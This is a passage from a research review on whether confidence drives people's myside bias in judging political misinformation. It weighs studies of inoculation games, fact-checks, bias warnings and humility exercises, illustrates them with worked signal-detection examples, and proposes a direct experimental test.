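A simple confirmation bias, equally strong at every level of confidence, lowered accuracy from 85% to about 77%. A bias that grew stronger with confidence did much less harm, because people are usually less confident when they are wrong and so remain open to correction. Its effect depended on metacognitive efficiency (the M-ratio). People with this bias did worse than unbiased people when the M-ratio was below 1. There was no significant difference at 1, and above 1 they did better, but only by 2 or 3 percentage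 points.

The benefit arises because a simulated person with an M-ratio above 1 has extra information. Their confidence depends partly on a separate piece of evidence that they did not use for the initial decision. If that evidence suggests a mistake, their confidence falls and they attend more to later evidence. But the unbiased person in the simulation never uses this extra evidence. A Bayesian who combined the initial, extra and later evidence would be at least as accurate as the biased person, so the bias is a rough substitute for using everything one knows.

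Measured M-ratios give little reason to think that most people benefit from a confidence-weighted bias. The average was close to 1 for political news in the survey that Geers and colleagues analysed, 0.86 for the headlines used by Dobbs and colleagues, and only 0.47 for climate science in Germany. If the simulation applied to these topics, the bias would barely change people's accuracy on the political news, lower it slightly on the headlines, and lower it more on climate science.

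The simulation also assumes that new evidence is honest. In real life, some of it comes from people who want to mislead, and Rollwage and colleagues acknowledge that a confirmation bias might then help. A person with an accurate view who ignores most attacks on it will avoid many falsehoods. But an ordinary Bayesian who knows that some sources are unreliable will also avoid many falsehoods, and can still learn from the reliable sources.

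### What each account predicts about confidence

The accounts differ about which kind of confidence should matter and when.

| Account | Prediction about confidence | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Prior beliefs | Bias rises with confidence in the view that the claims concern, and disappears in people who are undecided | Confidence in one's views predicts bias weakly; people with newly assigned identities show bias without prior differences in knowledge |
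| Identity protection | Bias depends on how much the group matters, and confidence adds nothing once this is equal | Assigned identities cause bias; how strongly people identify with those who share their views does not predict it |
| Confidence-weighted evidence | Confidence reduces the effect of opposing evidence, most harmfully in people with poor insight | Supported for moving dots; not tested with thresholds for political claims |

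The identity account fits the experiments on assigned teams but does not explain well why some people are more biased than others. Bias had no clear link with group identification, and self-affirmation did not detectably reduce it. The account is still consistent with the correlation between confidence and bias, because people may be surest of the beliefs that matter most to their group. Confidence would then be a sign of a strong identity rather than a separate cause of bias.

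The prior account makes two further predictions that are easier to check, but neither has much support. The first is that bias should shrink as d′ rises. Gawronski and colleagues found no overall relationship between the two, and a slightly positive correlation in their first experiment. However, more discerning people may also have stronger opinions, which would hide the expected relationship.

An experiment that changes d′ in randomly chosen people avoids this problem. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports such an experiment, which found no change in the effect of political fit. But the result is not precise enough to reject the prediction, because the expected increase in bias would have fallen outside the study's 95% interval only if time pressure had lowered d′ by more than a quarter.

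The second prediction is that people who think they are good at spotting false news will show less bias. People rarely know their real d′, so a rational person would have to set their thresholds according to how discerning they think they are. The more discerning they think they are, the more they should rely on the claim itself rather than their politics. In their first experiment, Gawronski and colleagues found instead that people who rated their ability higher showed more bias. Participants rated themselves after the task, which may have affected the result, but it still counts against the view that confident people are simply good Bayesians with strong priors.

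## Does lowering confidence reduce bias?

Nobody has yet shown that making people less confident in their views reduces their myside bias. If confidence causes the bias, people who become less sure should accept their own side's claims less readily and the other side's more readily. The self-affirmation experiment described earlier found no such change, though it altered confidence only slightly. Most other attempts have made people more cautious about everything or changed something other than confidence in their views.

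### Three ways to believe fewer falsehoods

In their 2024 framework for interventions against misinformation, Gawronski and colleagues propose a two-step test. Researchers first check whether people believe or share fewer falsehoods. They then use true and false claims from both sides to check whether truth sensitivity, the overall threshold or myside bias has changed.

The second step is necessary because different changes can have the same effect on belief in a falsehood. Suppose someone has a d′ of 1 and thresholds of −0.5 for congruent claims and +0.5 for incongruent ones. Each of the three interventions below reduces the share of congruent falsehoods they believe from 50% to 38%.

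| Effect of the intervention | Congruent: true / false accepted | Incongruent: true / false accepted | d′ | Myside bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% / 50% | 50% / 16% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Doubting everything (both thresholds rise by 0.3) | 76% / 38% | 38% / 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Less bias (thresholds of −0.2 and +0.2) | 76% / 38% | 62% / 24% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Better discernment | 90% / 38% | 62% / 10% | 1.6 | 1.0 |

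General doubt and better discernment both reduce average belief in falsehoods from 33% to 24%, so they would look equally effective in a study that used only false claims. But people who become more doubtful of all claims also reject more true ones, and make about as many mistakes in total as before.

The first step of the test could also lead researchers to reject an intervention that does reduce bias. In the example, cutting bias by more than half lowers average belief in falsehoods only from 33% to 31%, because the person now believes more of the other side's falsehoods. Gawronski and colleagues note that an intervention can work by reducing myside bias alone. This is most likely for people who mainly see their own side's claims.

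### When people doubt everything

Some online games try to "inoculate" players against misinformation by teaching them common methods of manipulation. Gawronski and colleagues cite a reanalysis suggesting that these games made people more reluctant to believe anything but did not make them better at telling true from false. The original studies did not vary which side the claims favored, so the games could have increased myside bias without anyone noticing.

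*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, is more favourable to inoculation. It cites a meta-analysis in which inoculation improved discernment overall, and suggests that general scepticism may be an artefact of study design.

More familiar interventions can also increase general doubt. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions each of fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. The researchers randomly assigned 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong to one of the six versions or a control group. Participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements from 1 to 4.

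In the United States, five of the six versions lowered ratings of the false statements, by 0.14 to 0.37 points. Four of the six lowered ratings of the true statements, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. Tips for spotting biased news lowered ratings of only the true statements. Only the fact-checks improved discernment. The results in Poland were broadly similar, while those in Hong Kong were mostly not significant. In a follow-up survey of the Americans a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

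The researchers chose statements that Democrats and Republicans found equally plausible, so the study could not show whether myside bias changed. It does show that an intervention can easily reduce belief in falsehoods without improving judgement.

General doubt is also a problem when most news is true, as Hoes and colleagues point out. Suppose that 95 of every 100 claims the person in the table sees are true, and that half of the true claims and half of the false ones are congruent. For every 100 claims seen, doubting everything would make them reject about ten more true ones but believe only about 0.5 fewer false ones.

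### Telling people that they are biased

In two experiments reported in *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing*, Marie, Altay and Strickland (2023) warned participants that they were probably most biased on the issues they had called absolutely important, and listed those issues. People preferred to share stories that matched their views, by 0.36 standardised units for true stories and 0.30 for false ones. The warning reduced this preference by 0.08 for true stories and 0.09 for false ones, and both reductions were on the border of statistical significance.

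A later experiment with 965 people came closer to the design that Gawronski and colleagues recommend because it used true and false stories from both sides. Some participants read that sharing falsehoods could damage their reputation, and that people think least critically about issues on which they hold extreme positions. They then rated how well each story fitted their political goals before deciding whether to share it.

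These participants became less willing to share partisan stories, whether false (by 0.20 units) or true (by 0.17). But their preference for congruent stories hardly changed (by 0.01 for false stories and 0.02 for true ones). This resembles the "doubting everything" row of the table, although it concerns sharing rather than belief. Willingness to share fell most (by 0.43) for true stories with no political slant, where there was the least reason to reduce it.

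Myside bias might even have grown in such an experiment. If people share 40% of congruent stories and 20% of incongruent ones, and both rates fall by 10 percentage points, the gap between them stays at 20 points. But the gap between the thresholds grows from 0.59 to 0.76, because a drop from 20% to 10% is larger on the z scale than a drop from 40% to 30%.

A study of memory had a more promising result. People sometimes "remember" events that a fake news story invented, especially if the story suits their politics. In *Drawing Participants Attention to Their Own Biases Reduces Formation of False Memories* (2025), researchers recruited 1,026 Democrats and Republicans and gave a random group of them a demonstration of their own bias before showing everyone true and false political stories. That group reported fewer false memories, particularly of stories that suited their politics.

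Either a smaller bias or greater doubt about everything would explain this. In the table, doubting everything reduces belief in congruent falsehoods by 12 percentage points and in incongruent ones by only 6, even though the bias stays the same. The demonstration also worked, though somewhat less well, for people who experienced no bias during it, so it may have acted partly as a general warning to be careful.

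### Making people humbler

None of these warnings addressed confidence directly. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Fallibility Salience Increases Intellectual Humility*, came closer by reminding people that they can be wrong. Their three studies included 889 people in total. In the first, people became better at telling true political claims from false ones when they investigated them. In the second, humbler people investigated more. The third tested whether the reminder made people humbler.

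Together, the studies suggest that reminding people that they are fallible could raise truth sensitivity by encouraging them to check claims. The studies are not evidence that such reminders reduce myside bias, because people can check more claims and still favour their own side when the answer is unclear. Koetke cautions in PsyPost's *Intellectually humble individuals are more likely to investigate political misinformation* that the studies took place in controlled settings.

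Very short exercises seem to change humility only a little. In *Can reasoning make you humble?*, Ruzzante, Nuti Budini Gattai and colleagues (2025) gave people factual tests, expecting the questions to remind them how little they knew. Among 260 volunteers, average humility rose from 4.10 to 4.18 out of 5, or about 0.13 standard deviations. In a second study, 828 Italian participants took the test two weeks after the first humility questionnaire, and their average humility rose from 71.1 to 72.2 out of 100, or about 0.07 standard deviations. Neither study had a control group, so people's answers might have shifted without the test.

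Even if these increases are real, they are too small to affect bias much. In the studies by Hubeny and colleagues, humility as a trait had a combined correlation of about −0.09 with myside bias. If that correlation were entirely due to humility reducing bias, an exercise that raised humility by 0.13 standard deviations would reduce bias by about 0.01 standard deviations, which is too small for any realistic experiment to detect.

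A more forceful method is to ask people to explain how something works. People tend to overestimate how well they understand things, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. PsyPost's *Exposing gaps in knowledge makes people more receptive to expert opinion* describes a study in which people discovered such gaps in their knowledge. Afterward, they revised their beliefs much more in response to expert opinion than to public opinion, which they had not done before. Failing to explain how a helicopter takes off had a similar effect even on beliefs about unrelated economic issues such as Medicare.

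These people distinguished between better and worse sources, so they did not simply become easier to persuade. But the philosopher Neil Levy is less optimistic about humility. In *Too humble for words* (2023), he cites experiments in which induced humility made people less confident in beliefs they had good reason to hold.

In the previous section's example, someone who was 90% sure of a view judged 74% of claims correctly if the view was right and 57% if it was wrong. If they became only 60% sure and adjusted their thresholds to match, their accuracy would fall by about three percentage points, to 71%, if the view was right and rise by about ten, to 67%, if it was wrong. With these invented numbers, lowering confidence improves accuracy on average only if views held with 90% confidence are wrong more than about a quarter of the time.

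### Are confident people harder to correct?

Confidence could also make people resist correction after they have accepted a falsehood. Anson tested this in surveys of 1,021 Americans in 2019 and 1,209 in 2021. Participants took a five-question politics quiz and estimated how well they had done. Some then read that between 80% and 95% of 1,000 other respondents, who were fictional, had rejected five false political statements.

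In 2019, this message made people who had judged their quiz performance accurately more sceptical of the false statements, in most cases by over 5 percentage points. Overconfident people hardly reacted. In 2021, Anson also told a random group how they had actually done on the quiz. The message about other respondents raised scepticism by 4.4% among overconfident people who got this feedback, compared with only about 0.1% among those who did not.

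This is some of the best evidence that lowering confidence can change how people respond to misinformation. However, the feedback lowered people's confidence in their political knowledge, not in their political views. And because all five statements were false, the result could reflect either better discernment or greater willingness to follow a majority. The people who had just learned their scores might also have followed the fictional majority if it had rejected true statements.

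Binnendyk and Wang (2024), in *Does overconfidence undermine misinformation interventions?*, used the blurred-image task to measure general overconfidence. In an experiment with 1,000 people, inoculation improved discernment by 0.75 points for someone with an overconfidence score of zero, but by 0.23 points less for each one-point increase in that score. In a separate study, a fact-check lowered belief by 1.01 points at a score of zero and only slightly less, 0.95 points, at a score of one. Both differences were only just significant (p = 0.042 and 0.034), and neither study changed anyone's confidence.

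People with some kinds of certainty accept corrections more readily. In *Updating false beliefs*, Olcaysoy Okten, Huang and Oettingen (2022) asked 235 Americans to judge 60 trivia statements, including misconceptions such as the claim that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb. Participants learned the right answer after each statement and later judged them all again. On average, they corrected 65% of their false beliefs.

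People with more "misplaced certainty", who agreed with statements such as "I know things that are unknowable", corrected fewer mistakes (a correlation of −0.39). People with more "well-placed certainty", who said they knew things that can be known, corrected slightly more (0.18). The researchers also cite evidence that people are especially likely to correct a mistake they had been sure about, because the right answer surprises them.

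People with misplaced certainty also replaced more of their correct answers with wrong ones, so stubbornness alone doesn't explain their results. Olcaysoy Okten and colleagues suggest that these people may have paid less attention to the feedback. Inattentive people might also be more likely to agree with odd statements about knowing things that can't be known, in which case certainty would have little to do with the result.

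Humility does not clearly make people give up false beliefs either. Gollwitzer, Bao and Oettingen (2024), in *Intellectual humility as a tool to combat false beliefs*, recruited 495 people who doubted the safety of vaccines and 389 who thought the 2020 American presidential election might have been rigged. Participants could open up to five links to accurate information that contradicted their belief. Those who scored one point higher in humility on a seven-point scale opened about 30% more links.

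But reading more changed beliefs very little. The extra links read with each additional point of humility predicted a fall in false belief of only 0.08 points out of 100 in the vaccine study and 0.22 in the election study. Humility did not significantly predict the total change in belief right after reading in either study (p = 0.305 and 0.068).

Two months later, belief that the election was rigged had fallen more among humbler participants, by about 6 additional points for each point of humility. The links they had opened did not explain this difference. Humbler participants had started out more convinced that the election was rigged (a correlation of 0.21), so their belief had more room to fall. Only 198 of the 389 participants answered the later survey. The studies measured humility but did not try to change it. Everyone in them also started with a false belief, and humble people with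 true beliefs might be just as willing to read misleading arguments against those beliefs.

### Has anyone tested the causal claim directly?

Of the experiments that randomly assigned people to an intervention, only the self-affirmation experiment by Gawronski and colleagues seems to have both changed people's confidence in their views and measured their thresholds.

| Experiment | What the researchers tried to change | What the design could detect |
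|---|---|---|
| Hoes and colleagues | Belief in misinformation | Truth sensitivity and overall threshold, roughly |
| Marie and colleagues (965 people) | Partisan sharing | All three quantities, for sharing only |
| *Drawing Participants Attention to Their Own Biases Reduces Formation of False Memories* | Awareness of one's own bias | All three in principle, for memories only |
| Anson (2021 survey) | Confidence in one's political knowledge | Only whether people doubted false statements more |
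| Gawronski and colleagues (self-affirmation) | Feelings about oneself and confidence in one's views | All three, for both truth and sharing |

In 2023, Gawronski told PsyPost that his group was testing whether people become less susceptible to misinformation when they learn the limits of their knowledge. No published experiment of this kind appears to report thresholds for congruent and incongruent claims. In 2026, Banerjee and colleagues still left interventions that target confidence to future research.

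A direct test would need to lower confidence in a particular view and change as little else as possible. For example, researchers could ask some people to explain in detail how a policy they support would work, and ask others to explain something equally difficult but unrelated to politics. Before showing anyone a claim, they would check that confidence in the view had fallen and that self-rated ability and mood had not changed. The message described in PsyPost's *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation* would not be suitable, because it warned about overconfidence and four other pitfalls together.

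Participants would then judge claims from both sides, some true and some false, as true or false. The exercise should not contain any information about these claims, because participants could learn from it and change their answers. It also should not mention bias, since people who know what the researchers are looking for may deliberately favour the other side. If confidence causes the bias, the threshold for congruent claims should rise and the threshold for incongruent ones should fall. If both rise by the same amount, people have only become more sceptical. A follow-up at least a week later would show whether any change lasts.

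The exercise would also have to work much better than self-affirmation did. Suppose the whole link between confidence and bias is causal, so that lowering confidence by one standard deviation reduces bias by 0.168 standard deviations. If the exercise lowered confidence by one standard deviation, a study would need about 1,100 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the effect on bias. If it lowered confidence by half as much, the study would need about 4,500.

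The practical benefit might still be small. If bias varies between people as much as it did in the political study by Hubeny and colleagues, the stronger exercise would move each threshold by about 0.06. Someone who believed 50% of their own side's falsehoods would then believe about 48%.
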